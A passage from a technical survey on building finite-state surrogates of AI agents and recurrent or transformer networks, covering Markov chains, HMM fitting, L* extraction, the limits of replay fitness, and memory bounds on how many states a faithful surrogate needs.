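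No Markov chain of finite order can do the same. Once a run is longer than k reads, the context of an order-k chain is k reads in a row whether the total so far is odd or even, so the chain gives the same probability of stopping in both cases. The true probability is 0 when the total is odd and ½ when it is even. The average run has four reads, so a first-order chain stops after each read with probability ¼, and 57% of the runs it generates have an odd length. An order-10 chain is much more accurate because most runs end before its context fills up with reads, but about 2.5% of its runs still have an odd length.

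A state-merging method could also find these two states, since nodes at odd and even depths have different continuations. An HMM is more flexible because the same label can lead to different hidden states, and the surrogate then assigns a probability to each.

Counting doesn't work directly for an HMM because nobody observes the states. The standard solution is the Baum–Welch algorithm, which alternates between estimating the hidden states and re-estimating the probabilities:

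1. Choose the number of hidden states and fill in all the probabilities, usually at random.
2. Go through each trace forwards and compute f_t(i), the probability of the labels up to step t with the agent in state i at that point. Then go backwards and compute b_t(i), the probability of the remaining labels given state i at step t.
3. Combine the two into the probability that the agent was in state i at step t, which is f_t(i) · b_t(i) divided by the probability of the whole trace. Do the same for each move from one state to another.
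4. Treat these probabilities as fractional counts. The new probability of moving from i to j is the expected number of such moves divided by the expected number of visits to i, and the emission probabilities follow in the same way.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the traces stop becoming more likely.

Consider, for example, a run of two reads from the paired-reading agent. Suppose the initial guess is that runs start in state 1, and from there stay with probability 0.3, move to state 2 with 0.5 and end with 0.2. From state 2, they return to state 1 with probability 0.4, stay with 0.2 and end with 0.4. Two hidden paths could have produced this run. Staying in state 1 and then ending has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and moving to state 2 and then ending has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The second read therefore came from state 2 with probability 0.20/0.26, or 77%.

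The expected number of visits to state 1 is 1.23, and the expected number of moves from there to state 2 is 0.77, so the new probability of that move is 0.625. State 2 always ends the run in this tiny dataset, so its probability of ending rises to 1. This one round raises the probability of the run from 0.26 to 0.66.

The method can get stuck. In the same example, the probability of returning from state 2 to state 1 is now zero, and it stays zero in every later round because the fractional count for a move is proportional to its current probability. Fitting all the runs together, with some smoothing, avoids this. The method also gets stuck if both states start with identical probabilities. It then never separates them, and the HMM stays equivalent to the first-order chain, at 0.81 bits per read instead of 0.5. The usual precaution is to fit from several random starts and keep the best result.

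Cho and colleagues also fitted HMMs by this method, with as many hidden states as their own machines had. The HMMs permitted a similar share of steps as the machines on all twelve datasets. This comparison covers only which steps each model permits, so it doesn't show which type predicts better. Cho and colleagues prefer their own machines because a person can read the states.

| Method | What determines the states | In its favour | Main risk |
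|---|---|---|---|
| Counting at a fixed order | The last k labels | Fast, repeatable, simple error estimates | Older labels have no effect, and contexts multiply with k |
| Merging by last action | The last label | Readable states with many visits each | It merges histories with different futures |
| k-Tails | Continuations of up to k labels | It separates histories that differ within k steps | Rare continuations multiply the states |
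| Alergia | Frequencies of continuations | One label can have several states | Small differences need many visits |
| HMM with Baum–Welch | The modeller sets the number and the fit sets the meaning | Memory can last any number of steps | Poor local solutions, unnamed states |

### Results on twelve collections of agent runs

For each of their twelve datasets, Cho and colleagues built a machine from 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. The machines had 7 to 43 states and a replay fitness of at least 0.997, and each took 1 to 110 milliseconds to build.

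The number of states was identical across five random splits of the data. Cho and colleagues present this as a sign of stability, but it follows from having one state per label, since nearly any large sample of runs contains all the labels. Their conference abstract also calls the machines provably minimal, a claim that the full paper doesn't make and that would be wrong in general. For example, in the merged machine for the coding agent, the "test" and "edit" states permit exactly the same continuations, so a smaller machine could combine them.

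Cross-entropy is more informative about prediction. The averages below cover the five datasets for which the paper reports a full comparison.

| Model | Average bits per step | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Label frequencies only | 2.44 | 2.850 |
| RPNI machine | 3.40 | 4.284 |
| Machine merged by last action | 0.93 | 1.071 |
| Logistic regression on the last seven labels, plus the machine's state | 0.73 | 0.686 |

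RPNI has so many states that it predicts worse than label frequencies alone. On SWE-agent, it is barely better than treating all 24 labels as equally likely, which gives a loss of 4.585 bits. Most of its tens of thousands of states have so few visits that smoothing outweighs the evidence from the traces, as in the earlier example, where a step that was certain still had a loss of 3.6 bits.

The small machines predict far better, but only as well as a simpler model called a start-aware bigram. This is a table of how often each label follows each other label, with an extra row for the start of the run. Cho and colleagues compared the two on twelve datasets, and the cross-entropies agreed to within 0.0009 bits on all of them. This is as expected, because the machine's state is the last label, so its predictions are those of a first-order Markov chain. The machine also gives people a diagram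 to read.

One label of context achieves 83% to 99% of the total improvement from blind guessing to the best model, as Cho and colleagues emphasise, but blind guessing is a very low baseline. Compared with the chain, a regression that uses seven labels of context and the machine's state reduces surprise by about a fifth on average and by 36% on SWE-agent. Almost all of this reduction comes from the longer context, since the same regression without the state averages 0.748 bits instead of 0.729. The state can't add information to a model that already has the last label as an input, so the small gain from including it presumably comes from the way the regression handles sparse data.

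The gap on SWE-agent may be even larger. A small recurrent network that could use up to 50 preceding labels reached 0.507 bits, less than half the chain's 1.071. The comparison is rough, because the network's figure comes from a single split of the data and the others come from repeated cross-validation. Even so, the network and the regression differ by 0.18 bits on this dataset, while the paper describes them as within 0.05 bits of each other.

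A plausible reason SWE-agent needs more context is that half of its labels are user messages, which is how tool output appears in these traces. After a command and its output, the last label is "user message", so a first-order chain has no record of the command. The coding agent's two reads cause the same problem. A second label restores the command, which fits the drop from 1.06 to 0.80 bits in the estimates for increasing order. A third label lowers the estimate only to 0.79 bits, probably because it is usually another user message.

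### What replay fitness misses

The replay fitness of a dataset is the share of steps that the machine permits in each trace, averaged over the traces. A score of 0.997 means the machine permits nearly everything the agent did in the held-out runs. Fitness doesn't account for the probabilities or for sequences that the machine permits but the agent never produces.

The merged machine for the coding agent therefore scores exactly 1.0, even though it loses 0.5 bits per step and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making ten correct choices in a row after "read". EDSM's one-state machines also score 1.0.

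Fitness on the training traces also can't show that a merge was wrong. Cho and colleagues prove that merging only adds options to a state, so any trace that replayed before a merge still replays after it. In their method, only dropping rare transitions can lower training fitness. Choosing between machines by fitness therefore favours those that merge too much.

Cho and colleagues address this worry by testing whether their machines reject bad traces. On the datasets they tested, the machines rejected every trace of random labels and at least 99.9% of real traces with their steps shuffled. They also rejected 77% to 100% of traces with one label replaced by another, and 61% to 98% of traces with one step deleted. These results rule out the extreme case of a machine that permits everything. The machines also haven't just memorised their training traces, since most held-out traces replay even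 though their full sequence never occurs in the training data.

But the merged machine for the coding agent would also do well on these tests, even though it permits "test, read, test, read", which the agent never does. The machine permits only four of the nine possible label pairs and rejects any trace that contains one of the other five. A random trace of 30 steps has less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of passing, and a shuffled trace of seven loops has about a 1 in 80 million chance. If we replace one label at random, the machine rejects the result about 75% of the time, close to the 77% for the telecom part of the customer-service benchmark.

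Random and shuffled traces are easy to reject because they contain many adjacent label pairs that never occur in real traces. Faulty traces are harder to catch when all their adjacent pairs do occur in real traces, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that such traces can pass. An easy way to make one is to cut two real traces at a label they share and join the start of one to the end of the other. A last-action machine that accepts both original traces will also accept the splice, even if the combination makes little sense.

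### One machine for four language models

The customer-service benchmark contains runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all released in 2025. Because the pooled machine has a fitness of 1.000 on each model's runs, Cho and colleagues claim that the harness (the tools, tasks and prompts around the model) matters more than the model.

The pooled result is weak evidence for this. The machine includes every transition that occurs at least twice in any model's training runs, so it was almost certain to replay those models' runs well. A better test is to build a machine from one model's runs and replay the other models' runs on it. In that test, the average fitness was 0.962 on the airline tasks, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom. These high scores suggest a shared structure, although at 0.962 the machine blocks about one step in 26.

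If the harness sets the structure, the diagram doesn't distinguish the four models, and an auditor can't tell by replaying a new model's traces whether it behaves differently from the old one. On this benchmark, even the machines built separately from successful and failed runs have the same structure. They differ in how often each transition occurs, so predicting failure from them depends on frequencies and other measurements for each state.

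Dar found some evidence that frequencies do distinguish models by running Taxi on four agents that share one harness. The agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, had to decide which of 2,737 warnings from a code scanner were real vulnerabilities. Dar drew a state machine for each agent over eight behaviours. Claude and DeepSeek consult a tool with known vulnerability patterns just before they conclude, which the Gemini models rarely do. Gemini 2.5 Pro often concludes right after it reads the flagged code.

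The task still mattered more than the model in this study. Dar compared how often each behaviour occurred in pairs of runs, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Runs by two different models on the same warning scored 0.58, while runs by one model on two different warnings scored 0.29, only slightly above 0.23 for unrelated runs. This supports part of Cho and colleagues' interpretation, but all the runs here share the same harness, so the influence comes from the individual warning.

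### Why the second label matters in one study and not in the other

Dar also measured how much context helps, using a finer vocabulary of 29 behaviours on 10,515 runs with 87,140 steps in total. On held-out runs, knowing the current behaviour reduces the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, and also knowing the previous behaviour removes at most another 0.02 bits. Taken alone, this suggests a first-order chain is enough, but on SWE-agent the longer context removed more than a third of the remaining uncertainty.

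The difference in vocabulary probably explains much of the disagreement. Dar labels only the agent's steps and stores the tool output separately, so the preceding label is always an action. Suppose we inserted an uninformative "output" label after every step of Dar's traces. A first-order chain would predict the output labels perfectly, but it would have only "output" as context for each action, so it would average 4.2/2 = 2.1 bits per step. A second-order chain would also use the preceding action and average 3.3/2 = 1.65. The second label of context would then seem to save 0.45 bits per step, although the agents' behaviour would be the same.

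Sparse counts may also hide some dependence in Dar's data. The 29 behaviours form 841 possible pairs, with about 100 steps per pair on average and far fewer for the rare ones. Estimates from so few steps are noisy enough that they can cancel out a real gain on held-out runs. The logistic regression on SWE-agent is less affected because it gives each earlier label its own weight instead of using a separate row of probabilities for every combination. With a similar model, the gain in Dar's data might also be more than 0.02 bits.

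The tasks also differ. The code-scanning runs average about eight steps, with a maximum of 20, and end in a verdict. SWE-agent's runs are several times longer, and the agent repeatedly edits code and runs it, so there is more history that could affect its next step. When an agent checks a warning, its next step may depend mostly on what it has just found in the code, which the behaviour labels don't record.

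This also affects how to interpret the 0.02 bits. An uncertainty of 3.3 bits is equivalent to choosing among about ten equally likely behaviours. The figures support Dar's limited conclusion that drawing transitions between consecutive behaviours loses little at this level of detail. The chain may still predict the agent's next step poorly, even if it does nearly as well as any model that uses only the last two labels could.

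## Extracting a machine from a network that can be queried or opened

Gold's theorem limits a learner that has only recorded runs. Someone who has the network can do better, because they can run any sequence through it, including sequences it would reject. If they also have its weights, they can read its internal state after every symbol. Researchers developed most of the extraction methods that use this access between 2018 and 2024 and tested them on networks that are tiny by current standards.

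### Angluin's L*

In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that finds the smallest correct finite-state machine using two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine agrees with the network on every sequence and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the two disagree.

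Suppose a network reads sequences of e (edit) and t (test) and accepts a sequence unless it contains two edits in a row. L* builds a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation, and fills each cell with the answer to a membership query.

1. The table starts with the empty history, its extensions "e" and "t", and a single column for the empty continuation. The network accepts all three sequences, so the rows are identical and the table describes a machine with one state that accepts everything.
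2. An equivalence query shows that this machine is wrong. The counterexample might be "ee".
3. L* adds a column for the continuation that exposed the error, which is "e". The rows for the empty history and for "e" now differ, because an edit can follow the first but not the second. The history "e" therefore needs its own state.
4. L* extends "e" by each symbol to find out where the new state leads. The history "ee" has yet another pattern, since the network rejects it whatever comes next, so it becomes a third state. Extending "ee" produces no new patterns.
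5. A second equivalence query confirms the three-state machine.

| History | Followed by nothing | Followed by e | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | 1 |
| e | accept | reject | 2 |
| ee | reject | reject | 3 |
| t | accept | accept | 1 |
| et | accept | accept | 1 |
| eee | reject | reject | 3 |
| eet | reject | reject | 3 |

The whole table requires only 11 different sequences. Its columns are distinguishing sequences. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) explains L* as an application of the Myhill–Nerode theorem. L* creates a new state only when it has found a continuation that requires one, so it never proposes more states than the smallest correct machine has.

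The equivalence query is essential because, after step 1, every answer from the network was consistent with a machine that accepts everything, and only the counterexample ruled that machine out. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) uses L#, a faster successor to L*. With a perfect source of counterexamples, the number of queries L# needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of symbols and the length of the longest counterexample. But the paper notes that such a source often doesn't exist for a black-box system. Nobody can check infinitely many sequences, so in practice some kind of search has to replace the equivalence query.

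### Searching for counterexamples in the hidden states

Random sampling is the simplest way to search for counterexamples, but it works badly when the proposed machine is nearly right. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) instead uses the network's hidden states, the vectors it carries from symbol to symbol. It divides the space of these vectors into regions and treats each region as a state of a second, rougher machine. If this machine and the one from L* disagree, at least one of them doesn't match the network.

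The search follows both machines at once from their start states, trying every symbol, and pairs each region with the L* state that the same sequence reaches. It stops in two situations:

- **The network and the L* machine classify a sequence differently.** That sequence is a counterexample.
- **One region is paired with two L* states.** Some continuation distinguishes those states, because the L* machine has no duplicates. The search adds this continuation to the histories that reached the region and runs the results through the network. If the network disagrees with the L* machine on any of them, the search has found a counterexample. If the L* machine is right about all of them, the region is too coarse, so the search splits it and starts again.

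Suppose L* has proposed the correct three-state machine for edits and tests, but all the network's hidden vectors are still in one region. The L* machine puts the empty history and "e" in different states because adding "e" to each gives one history it accepts, "e", and one it rejects, "ee". The network also accepts "e" and rejects "ee", so the search splits the region between the two histories' hidden vectors with a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Each such split adds just one region.

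The search can end too early if it starts with a single region. The one-state machine from step 1 would pass, because the search would try only the empty sequence, "e" and "t", all of which the network accepts. Weiss and colleagues therefore supply one accepted and one rejected sequence and check every proposed machine against both. They also make the first split much finer than the later ones. In their experiments, they split along the ten dimensions in which the vectors differ most, which gives up to 1,024 regions.

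The method checks every counterexample against the network, so each state in the final machine reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. The final machine can still miss other differences, because the two machines can match each other and both differ from the network.

The method worked well on networks that had learned a simple rule. It extracted the correct machine in under two seconds from each network trained on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages of 0s and 1s that are the usual benchmark in this field. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on larger, randomly generated machines and recovered the exact machine from 36 of them, with a limit of 30 seconds each. An older method, which divides every dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals in advance, had not finished on their networks after 1,000 seconds and had often created more than 60,000 states.

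### Errors in networks that had scored perfectly

The search also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses, and both correctly classified all of the roughly 44,600 training strings, which had up to 11 levels of nesting. No finite-state machine can recognise this language at every depth, just as none can track an unlimited number of open files. Each machine that L* proposed was correct only up to some depth, and each counterexample extended this depth by one level. The machines reached eight levels, compared with two or three when random sampling supplied the counterexamples. Towards the end, the search found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted.

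Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. In 1.6 seconds, the search found that the network accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. It soon also found "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues say that such cases are "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test scores.

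But they could not extract a useful machine from the email network. After about three minutes, L* proposed a machine with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random. L* treats every irregularity in the network as a real difference that needs more states, so many small errors lead to a huge machine. An auditor would have no surrogate to work with, but would still learn that the network has errors and what some of them look like, which may be more valuable than a diagram.

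### Merging histories with similar hidden states

State merging can also use hidden states, and it needs no equivalence queries. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) starts with a prefix tree, as the methods for recorded runs do. It runs the network on every history in the tree and records the hidden vector and whether the network accepts. Two nodes merge if the network gives both the same answer and their vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Minimisation then combines any remaining equivalent states.

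With 300 short strings per language, the method recovered the correct machine in all five trials for six of the seven Tomita grammars, and in three of five trials for the remaining one. The result depends heavily on the threshold. When Merrill and Tsilivis lowered it to 0.5 on one language, the method merged so many states that the machine accepted only the empty string.

The networks reached 100% accuracy within one or two passes through the training data, but further training made it easier to extract a machine from them. On one of the harder grammars, extracting a correct machine took far fewer strings after 20 passes than after two. For six of the seven grammars, the extracted machine also tended to have fewer states before minimisation as training continued.

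Merrill and Tsilivis tentatively suggest that continued training makes the weights larger and pushes each hidden unit towards −1 or +1. If every unit were exactly at one of these values, the network would have finitely many hidden states and be a finite-state machine. Whatever the explanation, two networks can behave identically on the test data while one is much easier to summarise, so a failed extraction is not good evidence that the behaviour is complicated.

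### Probabilistic machines from clustered hidden states

Networks that process ordinary text have vocabularies of thousands of words, and their behaviour rarely follows a simple rule. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by clustering the hidden vectors and fitting a probabilistic machine to the clusters. Each text becomes a sequence of cluster numbers followed by a label such as "positive" or "negative", and a variant of Alergia builds the machine from these sequences. The method starts with two clusters and adds one at a time until the machine reaches the fidelity the user asked for.

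Dong and colleagues tested this on 20 networks trained on the Tomita grammars, balanced parentheses and two sets of film reviews. Fidelity ranged from 82% to over 95%. A deterministic machine built from the same kind of clusters, but keeping only the most frequent transitions, reached 52% to about 65%. On the artificial languages, the L* method of Weiss and colleagues did better by about 3 percentage points on average, but it ran out of time on both sets of reviews, one of which has a vocabulary of 20,995 words.

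These fidelities are less impressive than they look, because the machine's input is the network's own sequence of clusters and not the text. To predict how the network will classify a new review, someone has to run the network on that review, record its hidden vectors and convert them to clusters. In one example, the sequence is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the machine gives "positive" a probability of 85%. By then the network has processed the entire review, and it computes its classification from the last hidden vector. If one cluster contains mostly vectors that lead to "positive", the machine can match the network very often without describing how words lead to classifications. Dong and colleagues say they intend the machine as an aid to interpretation and not as a standalone predictor. Its fidelity shouldn't be compared directly with that of a machine that works from the text alone.

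### Moore machines for game-playing networks

A network that plays a game has to choose actions, and its observations are images instead of symbols from a short list. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turn such a network into a Moore machine with actions as its outputs. They do this in five steps:

1. Run the trained network many times and record its hidden vectors and the features it computes from each image.
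2. Train two small networks, called quantised bottlenecks, to compress these vectors and reconstruct them. Every unit in the compressed version can only be −1, 0 or +1.
3. Insert the bottlenecks into the original network, so that its memory and its observations both have to pass through the compressed form. If its play gets worse, train it further to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Run the new network and list every compressed memory state, every compressed observation and every transition that occurs.
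5. Minimise the resulting machine.

On artificial tasks with a known correct machine, this method recovered the machine in 11 of 12 set-ups. On the Atari game Pong, the machine had 380 states before minimisation and 4 afterwards (3 with other bottleneck sizes), and its score stayed at 21, the maximum.

The method was less successful on two of the six games. In Breakout, the original network scored 773 and the best machine scored 423. In Space Invaders, the original scored 1,820 and the best machine 1,430. The scores fell because the bottlenecks reconstructed rare situations badly. After clearing the first board in Breakout, for instance, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the compressed network never does. Minimisation didn't contribute to the drop, since the scores were the same before and after it.

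Koul and colleagues used the small machines to work out how the networks use memory. In the Pong machine, each observation leads to the same action regardless of the current state, so they concluded that this policy doesn't need memory. The Bowling machine has only one observation symbol, so the policy plays a fixed sequence of actions whatever is on the screen.

### How minimisation can mislead

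Three years later, a group that included two of the same researchers argued that the minimised machines are a poor guide to how a policy makes decisions. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found that minimisation merges states that have little in common for a human observer. For example, four quite different moments in a game of Pong all led to the same state.

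Minimisation can make a policy seem to react to the screen when nothing in the recorded behaviour shows that it does. Suppose a policy repeats the actions up, up, down, down, and the screen looks slightly different at each step, giving screens 1 to 4. The full machine is a ring of four states with one exit each, so the current state alone determines the next. Minimisation can merge the two "up" states because screen 1 has only ever followed the first and screen 2 has only ever followed the second, so no recorded transition contradicts the merge. The two "down" states can be merged for the same reason. In the resulting two-state machine, screen 1 keeps the machine in "up" and screen 2 switches it to "down", so the next state now depends on the screen.

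This seems to happen on a large scale in the games. The Pong machine's 380 states and 374 observations allow 142,120 combinations, most of which probably never occurred, so there is a lot of freedom in how the machine can be minimised. For Boxing, Danesh and colleagues report a full machine with 1,274 states, none of which was a decision point, meaning a state where the next step depends on the observation. The minimised version had 19 states, all of them decision points.

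To fix this, they start from the full machine and simplify only its appearance. They replace each unbranched run of states with a single arrow labeled with the run's length, combine parallel arrows between the same two states, unroll loops that the policy follows only once, and shorten the warm-up before play begins. This leaves the decision points. At each one, they compare observations that led to different branches and compute which parts of the image account for the difference.

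They then test whether the decision matters, a step they call functional pruning. They remove one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and force the machine to take the most common branch instead. If the score doesn't fall by more than a set amount, they leave the branch out.

In Pong, this approach found a single decision point with three branches. The images that led to different branches were almost identical. The ball starts each round in a slightly different place depending on whether the round number is odd or even, and the policy had learned a separate routine for each case. Removing all branches but one made no difference to the score. Danesh and colleagues found the same result in all seven games they studied. After pruning, every policy was a fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on the screen. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and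 still scored 1,820.

One analysis describes the Pong network as reacting to the screen without memory, and the other as following a memorised routine without using the screen. Both can fit the same behaviour because these versions of the games are deterministic, so the current image and the number of steps so far contain nearly the same information. Runs of the unmodified game therefore can't show which of the two the network relies on. Pruning doesn't fully settle the question either, because the pruned machine is a different policy. It can get a good score without the observation, but the original network did respond to the ball's position.

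The approach was less useful when chance played a larger role. For CartPole, where the agent balances a pole from random starting positions, pruning left a readable machine with two decision points that depend mostly on how fast the pole is falling. For a simulated moon landing, pruning left 184 decision points in one machine and 230 in another. In versions of the Atari games with added randomness, different runs mostly passed through different states, and Danesh and colleagues could not always find a machine that was easy to analyse.

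### Giving a transformer a state

The methods that use hidden states assume a network that updates its state one symbol at a time. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, processes all the symbols of its input together and has no such state. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) construct a substitute for this state in small BERT-type transformers, which classify whole strings.

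The transformers that Zhang and colleagues study add a marker to the start of each string. After the last layer, the vector at the marker's position summarises the string, and a simple classifier uses it to accept or reject. Zhang and colleagues treat this vector as the state. But the transformer computes everything again when the string gets longer, so no rule leads from the old vector to the new one. They therefore train a recurrent network to give the same answers as the transformer and to end each string with a similar vector. They then apply the L* method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent network, so the extracted machine is a surrogate for that network, which is itself a surrogate for the transformer.

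The tests covered 16 languages, with on the order of a thousand strings for each, about half of which belonged to the language. The extracted machine agreed with the transformer on every test string for eight languages, and on 95% to 99% of strings for three more that the transformer had learned imperfectly. On the remaining five, the transformer was no better than chance.

| Language | Transformer is correct | Imitator agrees with transformer | Machine agrees with transformer |
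|---|---|---|---|
| No three 0s in a row | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 53% | 78% | 76% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 48% | 65% | 69% |
| Parity | 50% | 50% | 99.6% |

The five failed cases all require keeping a running count or remainder that a single symbol anywhere in the string can change. Divisibility by 4 is easier because it depends only on the last two digits.

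In the parity result, the extracted machine matched the transformer almost perfectly (99.6%), which is unexpected because the imitator it was extracted from agreed with the transformer only half the time. The most likely explanation is that the transformer gives nearly the same answer to every string and the machine happens to do so too. In that case, the 99.6% match is very weak evidence that the extraction succeeded.

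For languages that the transformers failed to learn, the extracted machines had around 30 states, although the correct machines have fewer than 10. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that transformers memorise sequences instead of learning the rule. That could be true, but many of the extra states may come from the imitator, since for divisibility by 3 it disagreed with the transformer on about a third of the strings.

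### Querying language models

A language model gives probabilities for the next symbol instead of accepting or rejecting a whole string. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L* by filling its table with these probabilities. Two histories can share a state if their table entries differ by no more than a fixed tolerance. On small recurrent language models, the resulting machines often predicted better than weighted automata extracted by an older algebraic method.

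The tolerance can make the states depend on which histories the algorithm merges first, which doesn't happen in ordinary L*. Suppose an agent edits next with a probability of 70% after one history, 74% after another and 78% after a third, and the tolerance is 5 points. The first two histories match and so do the last two, but the first and third don't, so the algorithm could merge the second with either. Rounding each probability to the nearest 10% avoids this, but it separates 74% from 76%. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) analyses learning from language models in terms of this difference between similarity and true equivalence.

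A large vocabulary is a more practical obstacle. For a machine with ten states, a table with ten columns has 310 cells if the language has three symbols, but about 5 million if the model has 50,000 tokens. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) therefore learns probabilistic machines from language models whose output is constrained. If a model may only produce digits, for instance, the table is small enough to fill. The machine describes the model under that constraint, and the unconstrained model may behave differently.

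In *$L^*LM$* (2024), a language model answers L*'s membership queries about a task, and the algorithm builds a machine from the answers. This machine describes the task according to the model's answers, and the model might act differently if it had to do the task. The prompt also accumulates the answers to earlier queries, so later answers may depend on the order of the questions. L* assumes that answers don't change in this way, and the method has to store each one and reuse it when a query is repeated.

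Nobody seems to have extracted a machine from a full tool-using agent by querying it yet. The two 2026 studies of such agents, by Cho and colleagues and by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, both use recorded runs. One likely reason is the number of queries needed. For an agent with 24 action labels and a machine of 25 states, a table with ten columns has 6,010 cells. The agent chooses at random, so each cell needs repeated runs, and 100 runs per cell give a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. That makes about 600,000 queries, each of which may involve a long transcript.

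The queries are also hard to set up. A label such as "edit" covers many possible edits, so the researcher has to choose a specific one and invent a plausible reply from the tools. If the agent never makes two edits in a row, the researcher has to write a transcript in which it does to see what it would do next. The agent may continue that transcript differently from one it had produced itself.

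## Dependencies that a small number of states cannot carry

Some behaviour needs so many states that no fitting or extraction method could produce a readable diagram of it, even with full access to the network. A short calculation can often show this before anyone fits a surrogate.

### The log₂(m) bound

A surrogate's past affects its future only through its current state. Once we know the state, the earlier labels don't improve the prediction of the later ones. We can turn this into a limit by using mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one thing saves in predicting another. Let X be the labels so far, Y the labels still to come, S the current state and m the number of states. Then

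I(X; Y) ≤ I(S; Y) ≤ H(S) ≤ log₂ m

The first step holds because everything X reveals about Y has to pass through S. The second holds because a state can't provide more information about the future than it takes to specify the state, which is its entropy H(S). The last holds because picking one of m options takes at most log₂ m bits. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) give this bound for hidden Markov models in *Prediction with a Short Memory*. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (2017) frames the limit as a requirement that the states of a correct model capture all the information that past and future share.

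For the coding agent that repeats a loop of testing, reading, editing and reading again, the past steps determine its position in the loop, and that position determines every later step. Past and future therefore share log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. The chain with one state per label can carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and it carries only 1 bit, which is whether the current step is a read.

A 25-state surrogate can carry at most 4.6 bits of information from one step to the next. Suppose a customer-service agent looks up a booking number at step 3 and cancels that booking at step 40. If there are 2²⁰ equally likely numbers, storing the number takes 20 bits, so an exact surrogate needs at least 1,048,576 states. A 25-state surrogate that generated its own traces would cancel the right booking in at most about one run in 42,000.

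This failure appears only if the labels include the booking number. If the labels are only "look up" and "cancel", 25 states may be plenty, but nobody can use the surrogate to check whether the agent cancels the right booking.

The bound can rule a surrogate out, but meeting it doesn't show that the surrogate is good enough. A fifth-order Markov chain over 24 labels has nearly 8 million contexts, well above the million needed for the booking number, but each context covers only the last five labels, so the number is lost once five others have followed. Sharan and colleagues also point out that some processes require exponentially more memory than the information shared by their past and future.

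Sharan and colleagues also prove that if past and future share I bits of information, the best chain of order k is on average within I/k bits per step of a perfect predictor. For an agent whose past and future share 2 bits, a chain of order 20 loses at most 0.1 bits per step on average, however far apart the dependent steps are. They treat this partly as a warning about using average error to judge a model. The booking number causes up to 20 bits of surprise at a single step, but in a run of 200 steps this adds at most 0.1 bits to the average. A surrogate can therefore have a good cross-entropy and still get a crucial step wrong.

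### How many states common dependencies need

The bound applies to the amount of information the surrogate has to carry, not the number of steps it has to carry it for. The agent that reads files in pairs needs only one bit, which two states can carry for any number of steps, but other patterns need far more.

| What the agent does | States in an exact surrogate | log₂ of that number |
|---|---|---|
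| Reads files in pairs | 2 | 1 |
| Stops after exactly 5 retries | 5 | 2.3 |
| Opens up to 100 interchangeable files and closes them all | 101 | 6.7 |
| Nests three kinds of job up to five deep | 364 | 8.5 |
| Checks ten files once each, in any order | 1,024 | 10 |
| Writes a plan of five steps, each of six possible kinds, then follows it | At least 7,776 | At least 12.9 |
| Reuses a 20-bit identifier | At least 1,048,576 | 20 |

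An agent that interrupts one job for another has to return to the first. Researchers usually study this kind of nesting with brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one that is still open. An exact model needs a separate state for each possible ordered list of open brackets. With three types of bracket and at most five open at once, that is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 states. A 25-state surrogate can handle only two levels exactly, since two levels take 13 states and three take 40. If all the brackets were of one type, only the depth would matter, and six states would cover all five levels.

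A network can store the same list with far fewer units than the diagram has nodes. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues prove in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) that an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, can generate these sequences with 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m hidden units, where k is the number of bracket types and m is now the maximum depth. For three types and depth five, that is 25 units. The network can reuse a few units for each level, while the diagram needs a separate node for every combination of levels. With 100,000 types and a depth of three, the LSTM uses 150 units, while an older construction that assigns one unit to each state uses roughly 10²⁰. A huge state count can therefore come from a simple mechanism that the diagram describes inefficiently.

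**Fixed budgets.** Suppose an agent always stops after 5 retries, and a surrogate puts all the retries in one state. To match the agent's average, the surrogate must stop with probability 0.2 after each retry. Like the chain fitted to the lists of broken functions, it makes exactly 5 in only 8% of runs, and its most common run has a single retry. It passes 10 retries in 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of runs, so using it to estimate the agent's worst-case cost would mean counting runs the agent never makes. Dar's code-scanning agents have a maximum of 20 steps, but a model with their average run length and a constant chance of stopping would let about 8% of runs continue past it.

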